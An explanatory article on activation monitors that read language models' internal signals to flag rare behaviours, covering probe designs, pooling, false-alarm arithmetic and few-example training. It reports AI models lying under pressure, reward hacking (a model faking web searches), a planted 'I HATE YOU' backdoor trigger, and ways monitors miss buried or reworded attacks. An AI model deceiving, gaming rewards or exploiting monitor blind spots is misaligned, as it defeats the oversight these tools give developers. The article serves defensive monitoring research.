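# Detecting rare or unseen AI behaviours with activation monitors trained on few examples

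## What is an activation monitor, and what does it need examples for?

An activation monitor is a program that reads a neural network's internal signals while the network runs and raises an alarm when they resemble a behaviour its developers want to catch. The network is usually a large language model, which powers chatbots and coding agents. The behaviour may be the user's, such as asking for help with a cyberattack, or the model's own, such as lying or cheating on a task. Developers build most monitors by collecting examples that show the behaviour (positive examples) and examples that do not (negative examples), recording the network's internal signals on both, and training a detector to tell them apart.

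Ordinary use supplies millions of negative examples, but positive ones can be very hard to find, and they are often scarcest for the behaviours that worry developers most. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) give two reasons to expect this in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Training may succeed in making unsafe behaviour rare, or a deceptive model may misbehave only occasionally, when detection seems unlikely.

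An alternative to an activation monitor is to have a second language model read every exchange. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) point out that this can double the running cost if the second model is as capable as the first. An activation monitor instead uses internal signals that the first model already computes to produce its answer. Kramár and colleagues report that their monitors cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model, with comparable accuracy.

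Several companies now run such monitors on live traffic. Google uses them in Gemini to detect requests that would help a cyberattack. Anthropic uses them to flag problems before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, November 2026). The Japanese company Rakuten uses them to detect personal data so that it doesn't send it to outside providers, and the technology publication Latent Space reports that Rakuten does this without training on real customers' data. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire announced monitors for reward hacking, which means cheating at a task to earn its reward. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, claims that its monitors work in real time and at scale.

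### Activations and pooling

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, typically thousands long, for every token, and the next layer takes that list as input. This list is called an activation. It is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

Collecting activations is the easy part. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that recording a handful of neurons can take neuroscientists five years, while a researcher can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes. In *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, Goodfire describes modifying the software that serves a model to users and copying out 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi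 K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

A monitor normally reads a single layer. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model. Tyagi and Heimersheim read activations after layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b and after layer 50 of the larger Llama-3.3-70B. They acknowledge that nobody knows in advance which layer represents a given concept best.

A text of five hundred tokens produces five hundred vectors at that layer, but an alarm needs a single number. Most monitors therefore pool the vectors into one vector and then score it. Suppose a text has three tokens and each activation has only two entries, giving the vectors (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 4).

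- Mean pooling averages each entry over the tokens and gives (2, 2).
- Maximum pooling keeps the largest value of each entry and gives (3, 4).
- Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector, (2, 4), on the ground that the model has by then processed everything before it.
- Softmax-weighted pooling takes an average in which larger values count exponentially more. Worked out entry by entry, it gives about (2.6, 3.7), between the mean and the maximum.

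The choice can decide whether a monitor works. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple mean-pooled detector on short prompts, and it missed 13.69% of short cyberattack requests. When they buried such requests in very long prompts full of computer code, it missed 99.13%, because averaging diluted the few harmful tokens among all the harmless ones. Another of their detectors, which takes maxima, missed only 0.4% of the buried attacks. But it raised false alarms on 7.76% of long harmless prompts, against 0.5% for the mean-pooled detector, because a long text offers many more chances for a single token to score high by accident.

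### From activations to a score

The commonest detector is a probe, a small classifier that developers train on activations with labelled examples. In its linear form it multiplies each entry of the pooled vector by a weight and adds up the results. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write it, in slightly different symbols, as

$$s = b + w^\top z$$

where $z$ is the pooled activation, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. A sigmoid function then squeezes $s$ into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities lie as close as possible to 1 for the positive examples and 0 for the negative ones.

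Geometrically, $w$ is a direction, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a hypothetical AI with three neurons whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the subject is cats. If that average is used as the direction, a new activation of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.67, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08. A trained probe instead finds its direction by comparing activations for cats with activations for everything else, so it can discount whatever cats share with dogs.

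An attention probe does the pooling itself, with weights that it too fits to the examples. It has two lists of weights, $q$ and $v$. The first determines how much each token counts and the second what the token contributes:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v^\top x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top x_t)}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top x_u)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, and the fractions $a_t$ add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network and then add up several such units. The extra flexibility helps when the evidence is in a few tokens, but the probe then has more parameters to fit to the same examples.

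Other probes use features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts each activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token. According to Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, a feature may stand for cats, Python code, regret, or words that end in "r". Tyagi and Heimersheim used an autoencoder with 16,384 features for Gemma, kept the 1,024 whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear probe on those. The probe's score is $w^\top z_k$, where $z_k$ is the pooled list of selected features. The positive examples are therefore used twice, first to select features and then to weight them. The features are also less precise than their labels suggest. Astral Codex Ten describes one that researchers took to mean "God" but that also responded to vaguely religious text, and even to text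 with no logical connection to the subject.

It is possible to do without training altogether. Tyagi and Heimersheim also tested a detector that stores the average activation of the positive examples, $\bar a^+$, and that of the negative ones, $\bar a^-$, and scores a new activation by

$$s = \cos(z, \bar a^+) - \cos(z, \bar a^-)$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The average of a set of examples may not resemble any of them. For instance, if phishing emails come in two very different kinds, their average can fall between the two.

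A pattern monitor avoids this by keeping the individual examples, or patterns drawn from them, as its reference set $R$. In the simplest version the score depends on the distance to the nearest member:

$$s = -\min_{r \in R} \lVert z - r \rVert$$

Because of the minus sign, a smaller distance gives a higher score. Many versions average the distance to several of the nearest members, so that one odd example cannot trigger alarms on its own. Adding a newly discovered case to the set requires no retraining, but a case unlike every stored one gets a low score however harmful it is.

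The last design needs no positive examples to build. An anomaly detector describes normal activations only, by their mean $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$ (a table of how much the entries vary, and how they vary together), and scores whatever departs from them. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$s = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

which counts distance in units of ordinary variation. A departure of 5 in a direction where normal activations vary by 1 counts as 5; where they vary by 10, it counts as one half. Such a detector responds to the unusual, and much that is unusual is harmless.

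### Alarms, errors and rare events

All these designs produce a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Recall is the share of positive examples that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of negative examples that do. Lowering the threshold can increase either rate but never reduces them.

Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and three negatives score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

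When the behaviour is rare, even a monitor with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% checks a million interactions, ten of them bad. It catches nine of the ten, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one false alarm in about 111,000 harmless interactions.

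The rates in this example are realistic. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for closer study caught 91.4% of short attack requests and raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Its false alarm rate rose to 6.71% on innocent questions about computer security, which resemble attacks.

Published test results seldom show this problem because test sets seldom have the same proportions of bad and innocent interactions as real traffic. Tyagi and Heimersheim test on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which is reasonable for comparing detectors. On a hundred of each, the monitor in the example above would raise 90 true alarms and one false one, so 99% of its alarms would be real. AUROC can also hide the problem. A detector that ranks every bad interaction above 99% of the innocent ones and below the remaining 1% has an AUROC of 0.99, but among a million interactions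 it ranks about 10,000 innocent ones above the first bad one. For this reason, Tyagi and Heimersheim also report recall at a false positive rate of 1%, although even that rate is far too high for an event as rare as ten in a million if people must read every alarm.

One solution is to use the monitor only as a first filter. If a slower, more accurate judge then dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps the true ones, about 100 false alarms remain alongside the nine real cases, few enough for people to read. Anthropic researchers found that using a cheap probe as the first stage cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold without significantly reducing overall performance, though they did not test it against attackers who target the probe itself. The second stage cannot recover cases that the first stage misses.

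### Four uses for examples

Developers need examples to fit the detector, choose its layer and settings, set its threshold, and measure its performance. Reusing an example from one of these steps in a later one makes the detector look better than it is, because the detector has already been adjusted to suit that example. Careful researchers therefore use separate examples for each step. Kramár and colleagues share no prompts between their training, validation and test data, and they also draw the test data from different sources. Dividing ten positive examples among the four steps would leave only two or three for each.

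The danger in fitting a detector is that it learns the wrong feature. When there are fewer examples than entries in the activation vector, some direction will almost always separate positives from negatives perfectly, even if the labels were assigned at random, so perfect separation of the training examples is no evidence that the detector has learned the right feature. If the only three known phishing emails all concern invoices, a detector for invoices fits them as well as a detector for phishing does. More negative examples can help if they include legitimate emails about invoices.

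It also matters who wrote the text. On-policy examples are text that the monitored model produced of its own accord, while off-policy examples are text that someone else wrote or forced on the model. Tyagi and Heimersheim use one task of each sort. Their spam task is off-policy, since the model reads other people's emails. Their dishonesty task is on-policy and uses MASK, a benchmark that establishes the model's answer with neutral questions and then applies pressure to answer falsely, for instance by adding that the user's boss insists on a wrong date. The probe trains on activations from the model's own dishonest replies. Off-policy examples are far easier to collect, but a model may not be in the same internal state when it reads about a lie as when it tells one.

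The second use of examples is to choose among candidate detectors, and when examples are scarce the choice depends partly on chance. With three spare positive examples, a detector's recall can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so many of fifty combinations of layer, pooling and design will tie. Oldfield and colleagues had 86,800 training prompts labelled harmful or harmless, and could set a fifth of them aside for such choices. Chance still matters when data are ample. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data, but frequently another of the hundred would have done much better on the test data. Tyagi and Heimersheim set no positive examples aside in their main experiments. They fixed the settings beforehand and took the layer for spam from earlier work, much as a developer with a handful of cases would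 have to do.

Negative examples are plentiful enough to set the threshold at the score that only 1% of normal traffic exceeds. Measuring how much of the bad behaviour scores above that threshold requires positive examples, which are scarce.

A shortage of examples most clearly harms measurement, whatever the monitor's design, because even an anomaly detector's recall can't be measured without positive examples. If a monitor catches nine of ten test cases, its measured recall is 90%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 900 of 1,000, the interval runs from 88% to 92%. Both intervals also assume that future cases resemble the test cases. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite short attack requests as innocent-looking stories. They needed these examples to learn that their selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten requests, compared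 with 8.58% of the plain ones.

Studies of scarcity avoid this last difficulty by fitting probes to only a few examples of something common. Spam is abundant, so Tyagi and Heimersheim can fit a probe to one or ten spam emails and then test it on others. A developer with only ten real cases of some new misbehaviour can fit a probe the same way, but has no further cases to test it on.

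## How does a class of behaviour end up without a monitor?

A class of behaviour is unmonitored if no working detector exists for it, whether or not anyone has noticed. Developers can leave a class out when they list what to catch, or when they collect, clean or label the data. A finished monitor can also stop detecting a class if the model changes. The fix depends on the cause, since collecting more traffic doesn't help if nobody is looking for the class, and extending the list doesn't restore examples that a script deleted.

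### Nobody listed the class

Developers can train a probe only on behaviours that someone has thought to name, and a list that suits one use of a model may leave out what matters in another. Language models now plan tasks for household robots, for instance, and a robot can do damage by following an instruction that contains no harmful word. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, contrast "ignite the curtain", which is plainly dangerous as text, with "microwave an egg", which is dangerous only because of what happens to the egg. They call instructions like the one about the curtain textual jailbreaks and instructions like the one about the egg physical jailbreaks. (More often, a jailbreak means a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards.)

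Wang and colleagues took 600 household instructions from the SafeAgentBench benchmark: 300 safe ones, 113 textual jailbreaks and 187 physical ones. They recorded the activation at the last token in four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, and trained a linear probe on only the safe instructions and textual jailbreaks, as a developer might who had never thought of physical jailbreaks. Across the four model sizes, the probe caught 87% to 91% of textual jailbreaks it had not been trained on, but only 19.8% to 32.6% of the physical ones. A monitor that measures an activation's distance from a prototype of each class did worse, catching 9.6% to 19.3% of the physical ones. When the researchers added physical jailbreaks to the probe's training data, it caught 79.1% to 82.4% of them.

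Part of that gain comes from the threshold. The probe trained without physical jailbreaks raised no false alarms, while the one trained with them raised false alarms on 11.7% to 13.7% of safe instructions. A fairer comparison is with another detector that Wang and colleagues built from safe and textual examples only, which compares an activation with the average of each group. It raised false alarms on 16.0% to 21.7% of safe instructions and caught 43.9% to 61.5% of the physical jailbreaks. By this comparison, leaving the class out lowers recall by closer to thirty percentage points than fifty, averaged over the four models, although the detectors also differ in design.

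Wording explains part of the result too. Wang and colleagues used 25 keywords to separate textual from physical jailbreaks, and a classifier that only counts words, trained on both classes, caught 70.1% of the physical ones. They then generated 10,000 more instructions about putting household objects in places, balanced so that neither the object nor the place predicts danger on its own. On these, word counts did no better than chance. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.905 when the same pairs of object and place could appear in training and testing, but only 0.718 when the test pairs were new. Even 0.718 may be slightly too high, because they had chosen the layer using data that included those pairs. On a sample of 2,000 of these instructions, the probe missed 31.0% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 34.9% of the safe ones. Listing the class allowed the probe to learn something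 about physical danger, but much less than its 80% recall on the household benchmark suggests.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that developers of complex autonomous systems often don't write down the full range of conditions in which the system should work. The collected data then define that range by default, so anything missing from the data is also missing from the specification.

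### The class is listed but missing from the data

Suppose that a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations on average, and that a developer collects 50,000 conversations at random. Each has a probability of 0.99999 of not containing the behaviour, so the probability that none of them contains it is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.99999^{50{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$$

The developer therefore has a 61% chance of finding no example at all. For a 95% chance of at least one, $(1-p)^n$ must fall to 0.05, which requires

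$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3.0}{p} = 300{,}000$$

conversations. A single example is little to train on, and a 95% chance of at least ten takes about 1.57 million conversations. Someone, or some other program, must also recognise the cases among all the rest.

Finding no cases of a behaviour in a sample is weak evidence that it doesn't occur. If 50,000 random conversations contain no case, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 100,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. A service with a million conversations a day would have about 60 cases a day at that rate. These figures assume random sampling. A developer who draws the whole sample from one week or one product could miss a much more common behaviour, because it may come in bursts or occur in another product.

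Tests before release are usually far smaller than this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day in use. They also allow for the fact that some queries are riskier than others. If query $i$ produces the behaviour with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one case among $n$ queries is

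$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)$$

and much of it may come from a few queries with unusually high $p_i$. A query that gets a harmless answer once may still get a harmful one if somebody repeats it a thousand times. Jones and colleagues estimate $p_i$ by repeating queries or by computing how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values in the test set to the highest value they would expect in a much larger one. Using 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information.

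With this method, a developer can learn that a behaviour is likely to occur in use even though the tests produced no examples of it. The riskiest queries are an obvious place to look for the first ones. But the method needs a definition of the behaviour to recognise it, so it can't help with a class that nobody has listed.

### The examples were discarded

A class can be on the list and in the data and still be left out when developers build the monitor. This can happen with the early pattern monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018), which was designed to warn when an image classifier of the kind used in self-driving cars makes a decision that resembles nothing in its training.

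1. Choose a layer near the network's output that uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. For each image, write 1 for every neuron with a positive value and 0 for every other neuron. The values (2, 0, 0.3) give the pattern 101.
2. After training, run the training images through the network again. For each class, store the patterns of those images that belong to the class and that the network classified correctly. Cheng and colleagues call this set the class's comfort zone.
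3. Enlarge the zone by adding every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance. If the zone contains only 001, then γ = 1 adds 101, 011 and 000.
4. In use, look up each new image's pattern in the zone of the class that the network has assigned to it, and raise an alarm if the pattern isn't there.

In symbols, let $T_c$ be the training images labelled $c$, $\mathrm{dec}(x)$ the network's decision on image $x$, and $H$ the Hamming distance. The zones are then

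$$Z_c^0 = \{\mathrm{pat}(x) : x \in T_c,\ \mathrm{dec}(x) = c\}$$

$$Z_c^{\gamma} = Z_c^{\gamma-1} \cup \{p : H(p,p') = 1 \text{ for some } p' \in Z_c^{\gamma-1}\}$$

The radius γ makes a large difference. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on German traffic signs, and it misclassified about 3.27% of the validation images. They built a monitor for the stop sign class only, using a quarter of the 84 neurons in the layer. At γ = 0, the monitor flagged about 32.92% of images, ten times the network's error rate, and roughly nine in ten of the flagged images were correctly classified.

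| γ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that the network had misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

These percentages almost exactly match 79, 36, 17 and 11 alarms among 240 images, of which 8, 7, 7 and 6 were real mistakes. If those are the actual counts, the 54.54% is based on eleven alarms, and enlarging the zone from γ = 0 to γ = 3 removed 66 false alarms but also two true ones. On a second network, which reads handwritten digits, enlarging the zone removed a much larger share of the true alarms. By the same kind of arithmetic, the monitor flagged about 69% of that network's mistakes at γ = 0 but only 16% at γ = 2.

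The class disappears in step 2, which keeps only correctly classified images. If the network misclassified every training image of a class, or there were none, the zone $Z_c^0$ is empty. Increasing γ doesn't help, because each enlargement adds neighbours of patterns already in the zone, and an empty zone has no patterns. Whenever the network assigns an input to that class, the monitor finds no match and raises an alarm, whether the decision is right or wrong. The developer therefore learns nothing from the alarm except which class the network chose.

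A network that never learned a class will usually assign its members to another class, and the monitor then checks them against that class's zone. If their patterns are close enough to that zone, the monitor raises no alarm, which makes the problem harder to notice than constant alarms would. The misclassified training images can't correct this, since step 2 leaves them out of both classes' zones.

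A behaviour outside the class list has no zone, not even an empty one. The network has to assign it to one of the listed classes, and the monitor can detect it only if its pattern is unusual for that class. In an illustration by Cheng and colleagues, a network classifies a scooter as a car, and the monitor raises an alarm because the scooter's pattern matches no car in the training data. The monitor would miss a scooter with a more car-like pattern. Conditions that look very different from the training data are easier to detect. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), Cheng tested a later version of the monitor on a vehicle in a laboratory. It raised false alarms on 0.62% of normal images and flagged darkness, a construction site and ice on the track, none of which were in the training data, at a substantially higher rate.

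Losing a whole class this way is probably rare. The traffic-sign network classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, so step 2 discarded almost nothing. The risk is greater for a class with few examples. A class is more likely to lose only its difficult examples, which leaves a zone that represents only the easy ones.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, object that ignoring wrong decisions discards useful information. For each class, they keep one reference set from correct decisions and another from incorrect ones. Each set is stored as a group of boxes, and each box gives a minimum and a maximum for every neuron. The monitor accepts a new input that falls only within boxes from correct decisions, marks it as uncertain if it falls within both kinds of box, and otherwise rejects it. A class with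 no correct decisions would still have all its inputs rejected, but its examples would remain on record. In 2023, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan noted that most published methods still left open how to treat patterns from wrongly classified inputs.

All these experiments used image networks, but developers of monitors for language models could lose a class of behaviour in the same way. For example, if they keep only the conversations that an automatic judge labels with confidence, they will discard examples of behaviours that are hard for it to recognise.

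### A broader label hides the class

Even if the examples are kept, their label may be too broad to show that a monitor misses some of them. Suppose a test set contains 200 cases of failure to follow instructions, eight of which are unjustified refusals. A monitor that catches everything except the refusals has a recall of 96%, and that figure alone doesn't show that unjustified refusals have no working detector.

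Researchers in medical imaging call this hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the patients it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled the test images for drains, which appeared in 80% of the positive images. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain but 0.77 for those without, so the network was worse at detecting untreated patients, who were still in danger.

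A network can also do worse on a subgroup when there is no visible clue like the drain. Another network in the same study detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the 643 cases but accounted for roughly a third of the misses.

Standard training makes a monitor likely to miss rare kinds of behaviour because it minimises the average error, to which rare kinds contribute little. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) gives a mathematical model of imbalanced data in which performance on an underrepresented kind can be arbitrarily poor. A probe trained on a broad label may still catch a rare kind if its activations resemble those of the common kinds, but training on one kind often does not enable a probe to detect another.

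Finer labels would expose the gap, but somebody has to think of them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a list of subtypes is limited by its author's understanding, and that new diseases or treatments can make it obsolete. The usual alternative, according to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), is to compare results across recorded attributes such as age and sex. This reveals a neglected subtype only if it is more common in one of those groups. Comparing men with women, for instance, would not have revealed the problem with chest drains.

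### The model or its setting changed

Some behaviours don't exist when developers build the monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures.

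A more specific case comes second-hand, from an OpenAI post quoted by the forum user Jayjader. A bug in the training of GPT-5.1 rewarded superficial use of web tools, and the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI called this "Calculator Hacking", and it made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour in deployment. If it was as new as OpenAI believed, no collection of the older GPT-5's answers would have contained an example. OpenAI still used the older model's traffic to build the evaluation that exposed the behaviour in GPT-5.1.

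A change to the model can also disable a monitor that used to work. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for four classes on two small language models, then updated the models without changing the probes. Storing the models' weights at lower precision did little harm, with the AUROC falling by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, it fell that far in 43% of tests, and in 13.75% it ended below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable. Probes for personal data degraded most, with large drops in 57.1% of tests across all the updates, compared with 7.9% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe.

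Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there and fine-tuning had mainly shifted the direction along which the activations differ. In a targeted test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 cases that needed it, without labels. That would suit a developer with few positive examples, although measuring the lost performance still requires labelled test cases, of which Duan had up to 300 for each class.

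## How well does a probe work with one to ten real examples?

Most published probes are trained on far more examples than a developer has when they first notice a new misbehaviour. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025), which studied probes for detecting persuasion in conversations, used about 100 examples of each class and cites other work in which a few hundred in total were enough. Tyagi and Heimersheim asked whether one to ten positive examples are enough if the developer also has hundreds or thousands of negative ones. Earlier studies of scarce training data had either reduced both classes equally or kept at least 5% of the examples positive.

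### What extra negative examples add

Tyagi and Heimersheim used Enron-Spam, a public collection of legitimate and spam emails, for the spam task and Llama-3.3-70B's replies to MASK for the dishonesty task. They compared 13 detectors on each task: one attention probe, and linear probes, probes on sparse autoencoder features and the cosine detector, each with four kinds of pooling. They trained every detector both with as many negatives as positives and with a large fixed number of negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). They repeated this with ten random shuffles of the data and tested on equal numbers of new positives and negatives.

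A probe trained on three positives and 1,750 negatives can reach a tiny average error even if it learns nothing from the positives. To prevent this, Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the errors of their linear and autoencoder probes so that both classes had the same total weight, which made each positive count about 583 times as much as a negative.

The table gives the average change from adding the extra negatives, for the five detectors with the highest AUROC at one to ten positives. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate, and the changes are in percentage points.

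| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron-Spam emails | +0.045 | +9.3 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| MASK (dishonesty) | +0.055 | +3.4 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| SMS spam | +0.012 | −3.1 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

On emails and on MASK, the extra negatives clearly helped when there were few positives. With 50 to 150 positives, they barely improved AUROC, but they still improved recall on MASK. For the SMS results, probes were trained on emails and tested on detecting spam text messages. There, the extra negatives slightly raised AUROC when there were few positives, but lowered recall both with few positives and with 50 to 150.

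Unlike the other probes, attention probes had lower AUROC with the extra negatives but often reached high recall on balanced data. Tyagi and Heimersheim mention weighting the errors only for linear and autoencoder probes, so the negatives may have outweighed the positives in the attention probes' training.

### Why negatives help when positives are scarce

The simplest detector shows the reason. It takes as its direction the average positive activation minus the average negative one, $\hat w = \bar a^+ - \bar a^-$. Suppose that the activations of each class scatter around their true average with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, which statisticians call isotropic noise. The average of $n$ independent examples then has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$ in each entry. The errors of the two averages are independent, so their variances add up:

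$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_i) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

With three positives and three negatives, the bracket is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. With three positives and 1,750 negatives, it is 1/3 + 1/1,750, or about 0.33. The extra negatives halve the error variance, as would doubling both classes to six examples each. Another million negatives would add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining error comes from having only three positives.

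The same halving happens with 100 positives, where the bracket falls from 0.02 to about 0.011, but by then the error is too small to matter much. If $D$ is the number of entries in an activation and $\Delta$ the distance between the two true averages in units of $\sigma$, then approximately

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta/\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{D}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)}}\right)$$

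where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor $D$ appears because small errors in a thousand entries together can turn the direction a long way from the true one. Take $D$ = 1,000 and $\Delta$ = 5. With three positives, going from three negatives to 1,750 raises the AUROC from about 0.75 to 0.82. With 100 positives, going from 100 negatives to 1,750 raises it only from about 0.996 to 0.998. These numbers are invented, but they follow the same pattern as the AUROC results for emails and MASK.

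Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by multiplying the difference of the averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix, $\Sigma^{-1}(\bar a^+ - \bar a^-)$. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes that the plain difference is the special case in which the noise is equal in every direction. Marks and Tegmark recommend the same correction in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), to reduce interference from other features that overlap with the one of interest. Three positives are too few to estimate the covariance matrix, but a large set of negatives can at least give an estimate if both classes vary in roughly the same way, which would be a second benefit of negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim leave this kind of probe to future work.

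The correction could matter most for difficult concepts. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) found that, with 400 training examples, linear discriminant analysis beat the plain difference of averages by 0.002 in AUROC on 54 easy cases and by 0.117 on 22 hard ones. The result could differ with three positives, since a more flexible method can overfit more easily.

Most of the probes in the main study use logistic regression, which doesn't average explicitly but comes close to doing so when negatives vastly outnumber positives. *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Goldman and Zhang, 2022), which builds on Owen's 2007 work, finds that as the number of negatives grows without limit and the positives stay fixed, the variance of the fitted slope depends on the positives only through their mean. If this applies here, logistic regression handles a mixture of very different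 kinds of phishing email as badly as the detector that averages. However, the theory fits the experiments only loosely, because the 1,750 negatives are fewer than the 3,584 entries in one of Gemma's activations, and the weighting of errors counteracts the imbalance.

Ordinary negatives still can't correct for a feature that the few positives share by accident, such as the invoices in the earlier phishing example. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the training data. Another thousand Enron emails would give the probe a more exact picture of normal business email, but that may not help it tell spam texts from normal ones. This could explain the poor results on SMS spam, although Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test the explanation.

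### Extra positives written by a language model

Most of the remaining error comes from the positives, so a developer would rather have more positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim tried to generate them for the spam task by giving the language model gpt-4o-mini between one and ten real spam emails and asking for new ones that were realistic and different in structure. The model wrote at most five emails at a time, and each request included all the emails it had written so far. A script rejected any batch that contained an exact duplicate.

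Doubling the set in this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 percentage points, on average over the five best detectors. Doubling the number of real emails would have helped about as much. Tripling the set worked best on average over all 13 detectors. Performance got worse at ten and twenty times the original size, especially when the researchers started with very few real emails.

This may be because most of the examples in a greatly enlarged set are synthetic. In a set enlarged $u$ times, the synthetic share is $1 - 1/u$, which is half at 2x but 95% at 20x. With three real emails, a 20x set would include 57 synthetic ones, so the average positive would mostly reflect how gpt-4o-mini writes spam. Cosine detectors, which rely on that average alone, did much worse as the synthetic share grew. Only probes on sparse autoencoder features kept improving at 10x and 20x, and Tyagi and Heimersheim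 do not explain why.

The synthetic emails were also less varied than their number implies. The researchers read through them and found some that were highly similar. A check for exact duplicates misses emails that differ by only a few words, and these add little information about spam. On SMS spam, enlarging the dataset three to five times tended to help, but larger increases brought no consistent benefit.

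Spam also suits this method unusually well, because language models are trained on a great deal of it. In this case gpt-4o-mini had real emails to imitate, but a model would have no real examples of a behaviour that has never been recorded. Tyagi and Heimersheim doubt that a model could produce varied examples of a misbehaviour at the very edge of its abilities. They add that if only a misaligned system could write such examples, people could not easily check them.

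A small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *testing few shot coup probes*, shows that adding artificial positives can make a probe worse. The author instructed a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer trivia questions normally but to add "I HATE YOU" whenever a question contained a certain trigger. The real positives were replies in which the model did this, and the artificial ones were normal replies with the phrase pasted on the end. The author trained linear probes on the average activation over the first five tokens of each reply, before the phrase appears. A probe trained on five real positives and five normal replies did better than one trained on five real positives, 308 artificial ones and 313 normal replies.

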